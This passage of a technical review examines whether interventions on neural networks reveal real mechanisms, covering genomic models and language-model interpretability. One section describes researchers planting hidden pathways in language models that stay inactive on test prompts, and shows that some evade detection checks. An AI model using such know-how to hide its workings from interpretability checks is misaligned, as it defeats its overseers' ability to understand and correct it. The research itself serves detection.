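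The evaluation also compares attention with the tree-based methods GENIE3 and GRNBoost2, but it scores them against databases of known regulatory links rather than knockdowns. In 500 brain cells, the AUROC was 0.523 for GENIE3, 0.526 for GRNBoost2 and 0.524 for attention. All three are close to chance, so the comparison does not show which method better recovers known links or which would better predict responses to a knockdown.

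### Ablating the "regulatory" heads

To intervene on the network rather than the cell, Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well each recovered known regulatory links, then set the output of the top-ranked heads to zero.

| Heads set to zero | AUROC of the links |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.704 |
| 5 highest-ranked | 0.704 |
| 20 highest-ranked | 0.703 |
| 50 highest-ranked | 0.701 |
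| 20 random | 0.697 |

Only the random ablation caused a significant drop. Kendiukhov concludes that the supposedly regulatory heads do not causally contribute to predicting the effects of knockdowns.

The design may not support this conclusion. The baseline AUROC of 0.704 is for links taken from layer 13. If the ablated networks' links also came from that layer, changing later parts of the network could not affect them. That would explain why ablating every head in layer 14, or the MLPs in layers 13 to 15, left the AUROC exactly at its baseline, while ablating the MLP in layer 8 lowered it. Known regulatory links appear mostly in the attention of late layers, so many of the highest-ranked heads probably come too late to affect this measure, whereas most random heads come earlier.

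Ablating the highest-ranked heads did change the network's own output, by 23 times as much as ablating the same number of random heads. These heads therefore matter by the first of the two tests. The experiment does not show whether they help the network predict biology, because its outcome measure was the quality of the attention links. A more direct test would delete a gene from the network's input, with and without these heads, and compare the predicted changes in the other genes with those measured in a real knockdown.

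Kendiukhov compared interventions in the network scGPT with CRISPR experiments in cells, using four datasets. Only one correlation remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it was weak (0.199). Interventions on single components may also give an incomplete picture of scGPT, because their separate effects clearly did not add up to the total effect in 10 of 16 comparisons.

### Changing one letter of DNA at a time

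Other networks take DNA itself as input, as a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T, and predict measurements such as how much RNA a cell makes from a gene. The standard way to intervene on them is in silico mutagenesis, which replaces one letter at a time with each of the three alternatives and runs the network again. If $x$ is the original sequence, $x_{i \to b}$ the same sequence with letter $b$ at position $i$, and $f$ the network's output, the score is

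$$\Delta_{i \to b} = f(x_{i \to b}) - f(x)$$

This score directly measures how a change to the sequence affects the model's output, so it cannot misdescribe the network in the way a gradient or a Shapley value can. But it covers only one change at a time to one original sequence, so it can miss binding sites that compensate for each other's loss.

Biologists can make the same changes in the laboratory. In a massively parallel reporter assay, they synthesise thousands of short DNA sequences, attach each to a reporter gene whose activity is easy to measure, and put them into cells. They can then compare the network's prediction for a mutation directly with the cell's response, though a reporter gene may behave differently from a gene in its normal place in the genome.

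### Enformer, 2021 to 2023

Researchers tested Enformer more thoroughly than any other network in this period. It takes about 200,000 letters of DNA around a gene as input. In *Effective gene expression prediction from sequence by integrating long-range interactions*, Avsec, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) reported that it could use enhancers up to 100,000 letters away. An enhancer is a stretch of DNA that increases a gene's activity, sometimes from far away. They scored candidate enhancers by gradients and by attention weights, then compared the scores with the results of two CRISPR screens that had silenced more than 10,000 candidates. Both scores ranked the confirmed enhancers about as well as a leading method that needs laboratory measurements as input.

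Karollus, Mauermeier and Gagneur (2023), in *Current sequence-based models capture gene expression determinants in promoters*, simulated several experiments with Enformer. In one, biologists had inserted 2,274 short promoter fragments at a fixed place in the genome of K562 cells and measured a reporter gene. Enformer's predictions had a correlation of 0.68 with the measurements. This may slightly overstate the agreement, because Karollus and colleagues tried two ways of representing each inserted sequence and reported the one that generally matched the experiments better.

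For enhancers, however, Enformer predicted much smaller effects than the CRISPR screens measured. To imitate the screens, Karollus and colleagues shuffled the letters of each enhancer 25 times and averaged the change in Enformer's prediction. Silencing the median confirmed enhancer in cells changed gene expression by about 20%, while shuffling it in the model changed predicted expression by only about 4%. The gap grew with the enhancer's distance from the gene. The 20% figure is probably somewhat too high, since the screens could detect only fairly large effects, but this is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference.

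Both papers can be right about the enhancers, because the 2021 test only required the confirmed enhancers to rank above the others, which they can do even if their effects are tiny.

Karollus and colleagues suggest a plausible reason why the networks underweight distant enhancers. Confirmed enhancers are mostly close to their genes, while sequences that merely look like enhancers are spread evenly, so a distant sequence that looks like an enhancer rarely is one. A network trained only to predict well will tend to give little weight to all such distant sequences, including the real enhancers.

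### Differences between people

Enformer learned from one reference genome, by comparing different genes. *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression from DNA* (Sasse, Ng and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it could also explain why the same gene is more active in one person than in another. The researchers gave Enformer the DNA of 839 people and compared its predictions with gene expression in those people's brains. For the gene DDX11, the correlation was 0.85, and in silico mutagenesis traced the prediction to the single variant that statistical analysis had also identified as the likely cause. But across 6,825 genes, the average correlation was 0.01. Predictions were significantly correlated with measured expression for 598 genes, and for 195 of these the correlation was negative.

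Sasse and colleagues also used in silico mutagenesis to find the source of these errors. In 85% of the 256 genes they examined, five or fewer variants dominated the predicted differences between people. When the predictions for a gene had the wrong sign, nearly all of these variants had a predicted effect opposite to their association with expression in the population.

Sasse and colleagues take this as strong evidence that Enformer has the variants' effects backwards. Another possible explanation is that people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so a variant that slightly raises expression may usually come with one that strongly lowers it. If Enformer gets the first variant's effect right but misses the second's, its predictions will have the wrong sign. Editing the variants separately in cells would distinguish the two explanations.

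PrediXcan, a set of linear models trained on differences between people, had an average correlation of 0.26 across 1,570 genes, compared with 0.02 for Enformer. To make predictions, a model can use any variant that people inherit along with the causal one.

### An attribution to the measuring enzyme

A network can also learn patterns from its training data that don't matter in the cell. Biologists find which stretches of DNA are open to proteins by exposing the DNA to an enzyme that cuts it wherever it is accessible, then counting the cuts. But the enzyme also cuts certain letter sequences more readily than others, regardless of what the cell is doing.

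Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues (2025), in *ChromBPNet*, trained a network to predict from DNA how many times an enzyme cuts a region and how those cuts are distributed within it. They calculated attributions with DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks. The attributions for the total number of cuts highlighted binding sites of known transcription factors. The attributions for the distribution also highlighted several patterns that matched no known factor but resembled the preferred sequence of Tn5, one of the enzymes used. Such patterns were much less common with another enzyme, DNase-I.

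These attributions correctly showed what the network had learned, but the patterns reflected the enzyme rather than gene regulation. A laboratory test could easily miss this. If a biologist mutated one of the patterns and repeated the measurement with Tn5, the distribution of cuts would change as the network predicted. To expose the error, the biologist would have to measure something else, such as whether a transcription factor still binds.

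ChromBPNet uses a second, smaller network to separate the enzyme's preference from the rest of the signal. Pampari and colleagues trained this network on closed regions of DNA, where transcription factors have little influence on the cuts. In open regions, it predicted the distribution of cuts fairly well but not their total, which supports the view that the enzyme's preference affects only the distribution.

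### AlphaGenome on the same tests

AlphaGenome takes a million letters of DNA as input and predicts 5,930 kinds of measurement for human DNA. It scores a mutation in less than a second, and according to *GIA* (2026), a public atlas now contains its predictions for about nine billion single-letter changes, roughly every possible one in the human genome. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, by its developers at Google DeepMind (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026), reports results on most of the tests previously used on Enformer.

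In reporter assays that tested single-letter changes at nearly every position in short regulatory sequences, AlphaGenome's accessibility predictions correlated at 0.57 with the measured effects, about the same as ChromBPNet's. Combining several of AlphaGenome's outputs with a regression raised the correlation to 0.65. These values are not comparable with Enformer's 0.68 because that figure came from differences between whole promoters.

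AlphaGenome did better on enhancers than Borzoi, a successor to Enformer, especially on those more than 10,000 letters from the gene. It ranked the enhancers in a CRISPR screen almost as well as a model trained specifically for that task. But both networks still underestimate the effects of very distant enhancers, so the longer input has reduced Enformer's main weakness but not removed it.

AlphaGenome also predicts the direction of a variant's effect better than Borzoi does. For variants that statistical analysis had identified as likely causes of differences in expression, its AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.75 for Borzoi. It is much worse at predicting the size of the effect. Across 17,675 such effects, the rank correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.50, but it was only 0.10 between their absolute values. This may be partly because the observed values are in normalised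 units that do not correspond directly to changes in expression.

In *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations*, Shen (2025) tested AlphaGenome on personal genomes, which Avsec and colleagues had not done. The test covered 300 genes in up to 50 tissues, with data from 953 people.

| Correlation between predicted and real expression | AlphaGenome | Enformer |
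| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 2,459 (72%) | 1,557 (45%) |
| Negative | 971 (28%) | 1,873 (55%) |

This is a clear improvement on Enformer, which did no better here than guessing the direction. The 28% is not comparable with the third of genes with the wrong sign in the study by Sasse and colleagues, because that study counted only significant correlations. Shen counted all of them, including those near zero, where the sign is mostly chance. Linear models and random forests trained on personal data were still more accurate than AlphaGenome for most genes.

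Shen also used in silico mutagenesis to compare AlphaGenome with a random forest on one gene, ABI3, where both models' predictions had a correlation of about 0.45 with real expression. Both models responded most to the same variant. The forest also responded to a second variant that hardly affected AlphaGenome, while AlphaGenome responded moderately to two others that did not affect the forest. Shen concludes that the two models capture different nonlinear relationships. However, changing one variant at a time cannot show how variants interact, and the forest may instead be using its second variant as a proxy for a neighbour that people inherit with it.

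In silico mutagenesis can reveal an interaction if a researcher repeats it on a second starting sequence. Avsec and colleagues did this for an insertion that activates the cancer gene TAL1 in some leukaemias. In the normal sequence, no mutation within 40 letters of the site affected the predicted activity of TAL1. With the insertion in place, the analysis highlighted a new binding site for the transcription factor MYB, and earlier experiments had also found that site. The analysis highlighted a second site nearby that affects the prediction only when the insertion is present. Nobody yet knows what the second site does in cells, but a biologist could test the prediction by mutating the site.

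*BEND 2.0* (2026) tested whether training on many people's genomes improves predictions of how gene expression differs between people. It fitted linear models to the DNA and gene expression of 729 people for 557 genes on chromosome 22. As a control, it shuffled the genomes among people from the same population. For genes seen in training, but in new people, using the right person's DNA raised the average correlation by 0.036 to 0.062, depending on how much DNA around the gene the model received. For genes in regions the model had not seen, there was no clear gain. The models had apparently learned which variants go with high or low expression of particular genes, rather than rules that apply to any gene. But they were linear and received at most 8,000 letters of DNA, so a large network trained on personal genomes might still learn such rules.

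## From a measured effect to a mechanism

A mechanism consists of the parts, connections and operations by which a cause produces its effect. Measuring an effect correctly may not be enough to identify its mechanism, because several mechanisms can produce the same effect. This can happen even with a computer chip, where an experimenter can remove any part and engineers already know how the chip works.

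In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. In one experiment, they removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the processor could still start three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 prevented all three games from starting. Removing any one of the remaining 385 affected only one or two games.

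The transistors carry out simple functions, such as addition, that any program can use. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that the chip contains "Donkey Kong transistors", as a researcher who did not know the chip might. Suppose one transistor handles the carry from one binary digit to the next, and only Donkey Kong needs that carry while starting up. Disabling the transistor would then stop only Donkey Kong. The effect is real, but it depends on what the three games do while starting up.

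Engineers explain that the chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, sends the contents of two registers (small memory cells) to an adder, and stores the result. This explanation does not follow from the list of 3,510 effects. Jonas and Kording think removing transistors would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation, because a game uses many functions at once.

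### Backup components

Suppose an attention head H adds 3 to a language model's preference for the right answer. A second head B adds nothing while H is active but adds 2.5 when H is inactive. Ablating H then lowers the preference by only 0.5, ablating B changes nothing, and ablating both lowers it by 3. The two inputs in the OR example also hid each other's effects, but both were active from the start. Here B becomes active only because H is ablated, so it plays no part in how the intact model produces this answer.

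*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports such compensation in language models recalling facts. When researchers knocked out one attention layer, another increased its effect. The paper calls this surprising because the compensation protects the model against damage that never occurs in normal use. Earlier work had found similar "backup heads" in GPT-2 Small.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how much Pythia-1B compensates when a single head is ablated, using a million tokens of the model's training text. To avoid measuring noise, it used only the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. The model compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, but only partly, so ablating them still changed the output a little. It even compensated for some heads in the last layer, where no heads or MLPs follow and only the final rescaling of the activations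 could compensate. A small ablation effect therefore does not always mean that a backup component exists.

An experimenter can measure what H itself contributes by ablating it while holding all later components at their original activity. In the example, this lowers the preference by 3. Both measurements are correct, because 0.5 is how far the preference would fall without H, while 3 is H's own contribution in the intact model.

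### States the network never enters

An intervention can also produce the expected answer through a part that the network never uses on natural inputs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, construct a small example network with three hidden units. The network assigns an input to class A if the units' activities sum to more than zero, and to class B otherwise. Each class has two natural activity patterns in the layer before these units. The intervention is meant to turn a class-B pattern into a class-A pattern by adding the difference between the two class averages.

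| Pattern | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, after the intervention | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, after the intervention | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Unit 3 is inactive for every natural pattern, yet it alone turns the first B into an A. An experimenter who saw only the answer would think the intervention had triggered the network's normal route to A. The second B becomes an A through unit 1, which a natural A also uses. Grant and colleagues write that the intervention succeeds only through the hidden pathway, unit 3, but this is true only of the first B.

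As a check, they move the altered pattern to the nearest mixture of natural class-A patterns. The network then no longer outputs A, which they take to confirm that the original effect was unnatural. But that mixture is the midpoint between the two natural A patterns, and the network classifies the midpoint as B. The case that used unit 1 therefore also fails the check.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how well researchers can detect such pathways in language models. They planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. By switching the pathways off, Liu and Chen could tell whether an intervention had depended on them. In one task, the model had to continue a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she".

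Some of the interventions came from distributed alignment search, which uses gradients to find a direction in the activations where replacing the activity changes the answer as intended. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of the method's successes relied mainly on the planted pathways when these involved new neurons or pushed existing ones outside their normal range. But when GPT-2 had to choose between "is" and "are", at most about 7% of the successes relied mainly on them, probably because the model's own signal was strong.

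On the pronoun task, interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to produce activity closer to natural activity than genuine successes did, so distance from natural activity was a poor warning sign there. Liu and Chen instead check later layers. They rerun the model while keeping each later neuron within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measure how much of the decision disappears. This check identified the wrong-mechanism successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when single neurons had left their normal range. When a pathway used an unusual combination of ordinary values, the AUROC in the three larger models was only 0.39 to 0.70.

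In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of the successes from standard interventions depended on out-of-range neurons. The exception was a version of the search that could not use the direction found by the ordinary search. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of that version's 154 successes on the "is" or "are" task depended on such neurons. The low rate for standard interventions is reassuring only about pathways that use out-of-range neurons. In the models with planted pathways, the same check detected 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes with out-of-range neurons, but at most 2.6% of those with unusual combinations.

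### General disturbance

Suppose a model chooses the correct one of two names with 90% probability. Almost any damage to the model will move this probability towards 50%. If ablating a supposed "name" feature lowers it to 70%, and ablating random features with equally large activity lowers it to 72% on average, only 2 points of the 20-point drop are specific to the feature.

A random disturbance can shift results in one direction. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), adding a random direction to the activations lowered the rate of "social" events by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. At the first strength, steering one way along a learned direction raised the rate by 23.7 points compared with the random direction, and steering the other way lowered it by 17.8. Compared with no steering, the changes were about +17.1 and −24.4 points. The learned direction clearly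 has its own effect, but whether the increase or the decrease looks larger depends on the baseline. The study used only one random direction, and another might have shifted the rate the other way.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used stricter controls to test a learned direction that encourages a chosen behaviour. There were three sets of controls: random directions of the same length, directions fitted by the same procedure to shuffled labels, and directions that disturbed the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The learned direction had an average effect of 0.124 on the study's scale, while the effects of all three controls stayed near zero. According to the paper, this does not make the direction a unique representation of the behaviour.

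Having a larger effect than random directions also does not show that a researcher has named the direction correctly. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) steered models towards treating a message as a request for recognition rather than criticism, and random directions of the same length did not have the same effect. But the steering also suppressed feedback that users had explicitly requested, reducing its rate from 0.77 to 0.07 in one model. The paper presents this test as evidence that the direction is specific to the user's intent, although a direction that simply reduced feedback would have had much the same result in that model.

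### A standard for rejecting mechanistic claims

*What Would Falsify It?* turns such controls into a general standard and applies it to the cue experiment from the first section, which tests whether a model uses the cue when it explains its answer. With the cue, three models gave the wrong answer it named 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations rarely mentioned it. For each common kind of evidence, the paper gives an alternative interpretation and a control that could reveal it.

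| Evidence for a mechanism | Alternative reading | Control | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A few components carry most of the cue's effect. | They matter for any fluent text. | random components of the same kind in the same layers | The chosen components had 1.85 times the effect of the random ones, and the rule required 2. |
| Activity copied from the answering run changes the explanation. | Any foreign activity would change it. | activity from a run with a different cue | The shifts were almost equal, at 0.194 and 0.189. |
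| A direction predicts the cue, and removing it changes the explanation. | The direction is readable but unused, or the fitting procedure creates the effect. | a direction fitted with scrambled cue labels | In Llama-3.2-3B, the scrambled direction had 61% to 76% of the effect. |

The first two results come from the development stage. Only the third kind of evidence reached the final test, which used a rule fixed in advance. If $\theta$ is the effect of the real direction and $\theta_0$ that of a control, the claim needs a $\theta$ that differs reliably from zero and a ratio

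$$R = \frac{|\theta_0|}{|\theta|}$$

whose 95% confidence interval lies entirely below 0.5. The control's own effect must also lie between −0.10 and 0.10, where 1 is the effect of actually changing the cue. This last condition hardly constrains anything here, because the largest cue effect in the study was only 0.0028, and every comparison met it.

A failed test means "not established", not that the model ignores the cue. This caution applies especially to the scrambled control, which could reject a real effect. The scrambled direction is still a weighted sum of real differences between activations under different cues, so removing it may also remove some information about the cue. The Llama-3.2-3B result would have passed if the control had been a random direction with typical activation geometry.

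A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the standard when the experimenter replaced the activity along the direction instead of removing it. But the replacement changed the model's activity about three times as much along the real direction as along the scrambled one, and about twelve times as much as along the random one. The larger effect may just reflect the larger change. Interventions can differ in strength even when their directions have the same length, so an experimenter has to measure how much each one changes the activity.

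### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even if an experimenter rules out backups, unnatural states and general disturbance, several candidate circuits may remain. For example, if two units both copy the input and the network outputs the larger of their values, a circuit with just one of the units, whichever it is, reproduces the output perfectly.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the possible explanations of a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR. An interpretation was valid if every neuron's activity matched the output of its gate, given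 the gates that fed into it. On average, a circuit had about 536 valid interpretations.

They also searched in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. Here they intervened by swapping activity between runs on different inputs. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, and there were 159 ways to assign their steps to neurons.

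As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number but still left more than one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts overstate the disagreement between explanations. A circuit with one unnecessary connection counts as a separate circuit, and the gate interpretations only had to match the network's normal activity. The 159 assignments are harder to dismiss, because they passed an intervention test. All of these alternatives exist within one trained network, while the differences in *FlyHack* were mostly between networks.

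Méloux and colleagues suggest that the lack of a unique explanation may not matter if people only want to predict or control the network's behaviour. This seems right as long as the competing explanations make the same predictions for the cases of interest. If their predictions differ for some new input or intervention, anyone who needs to predict that case must know which explanation is right.

### Choosing a level of detail

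Two different explanations can also both be right, because they describe the same mechanism at different levels of detail. Another network for XOR has inputs $a$ and $b$, two hidden units and one output:

$$h_1 = a + b, \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, a + b - 1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

The answer is "yes" if $y$ is above zero, which happens when exactly one input is 1. One description is that $h_1$ detects OR, $h_2$ detects AND, and the output checks for OR without AND. Another is that the hidden units count the ones and the output checks whether the count is one. Both are correct, but only the first also covers the effect of changing $h_2$ alone.

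Causal abstraction makes this idea precise. A researcher proposes an algorithm and a map that assigns parts of the network to the algorithm's variables. In an interchange intervention, the researcher uses activation patching on one of those parts, changes the algorithm's variable to match, and compares the network's answer with the algorithm's. For example, copying $h_2 = 1$ from the input (1, 1) into a run on (1, 0) gives $y = 1 - 2 = -1$, so the network's answer is "no". The algorithm's answer is also "no" when OR and AND are both true. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions on which the two answers agree.

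A researcher who finds perfect agreement can claim a mechanism at the chosen level without describing everything below it, just as engineers can explain an adder without mentioning every transistor. This is a good reply to the demand for one complete explanation, but it does not show which of two algorithms at the same level is right.

The test is also only as strict as the limits placed on the map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without any such limits, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. Their main assumptions are that each layer keeps all the information about the input, that some activity in each layer can produce any given answer, and that the network has enough neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order. Each input then produces a distinct pattern in every layer, which a sufficiently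 flexible map can translate into whatever variable the algorithm needs. After an intervention changes that variable, the map can translate it back into a pattern that produces the required answer, so the fit can come from computation in the map rather than in the network.

Experiments have produced such maps. Sutter and colleagues used the task with Mary and John, and an algorithm whose intermediate variable records the order of the names. With flexible maps, the algorithm had an accuracy of 100% on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In a different task, however, accuracy stayed near 50% for one of three algorithms even with a flexible map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the map was too small.

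With linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, accuracy on the name task came close to 100% only in the fully trained model. Restricting the map therefore makes the test informative again, but the researcher must assume that the network stores information linearly. The restriction also does not guarantee a unique or natural mechanism. Méloux and colleagues found their 159 assignments using simple groups of neurons, and the search that found Liu and Chen's hidden pathways was linear.

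### Evidence that narrows the candidates

Joint interventions can distinguish candidate mechanisms that predict the same effects for interventions on single components. If head B is a backup for head H, ablating both should do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects, whereas if they contribute independently, the damage should equal that sum. Similarly, biologists can separate a gene's direct effects from its indirect ones by holding the intermediate gene constant.

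In a rescue experiment, the researcher disables a part and then restores only the function it supposedly performs. Setting $h_2$ to zero in the XOR network above makes the network wrongly output "yes" when both inputs are 1. Replacing $h_2$ with a hand-written AND gate corrects this error, whereas an OR gate makes the network output "no" for every input. The result supports the claim that $h_2$ performs AND, though it does not show how the unit computes it. Jonas and Kording mention an equally demanding standard for the brain, which is to describe a region well enough to replace it with a synthetic one. Geneticists use rescue to check for unintended targets by adding a copy of the silenced gene that the guide cannot recognise. If the cell returns to normal, the loss of that gene caused the change.

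Random controls are most useful when they differ from the intervention only in what the claim is about, and when there are enough of them to show how much their effects vary. A claim about causal abstraction also needs a control that fits the same kind of map to a network with random weights. If the algorithm fits that network just as well, the result is no evidence of what the trained network has learned.

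Predictions on new inputs can also rule out candidates, but the inputs should differ in kind from those used to find the mechanism. Sutter and colleagues measured accuracy on prompts they had not used to fit the map, and the random networks still passed. In a small artificial network, Grant and colleagues fitted maps on one group of classes and tested them on another. The maps that pushed activity further from its natural distribution did worse on the new classes.

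For the microprocessor, the new inputs would be other programs. An engineer who knows that a transistor handles a carry in the adder can predict which programs will fail without it, but someone who knows only that Donkey Kong needs the transistor can't predict whether a fourth game will start.
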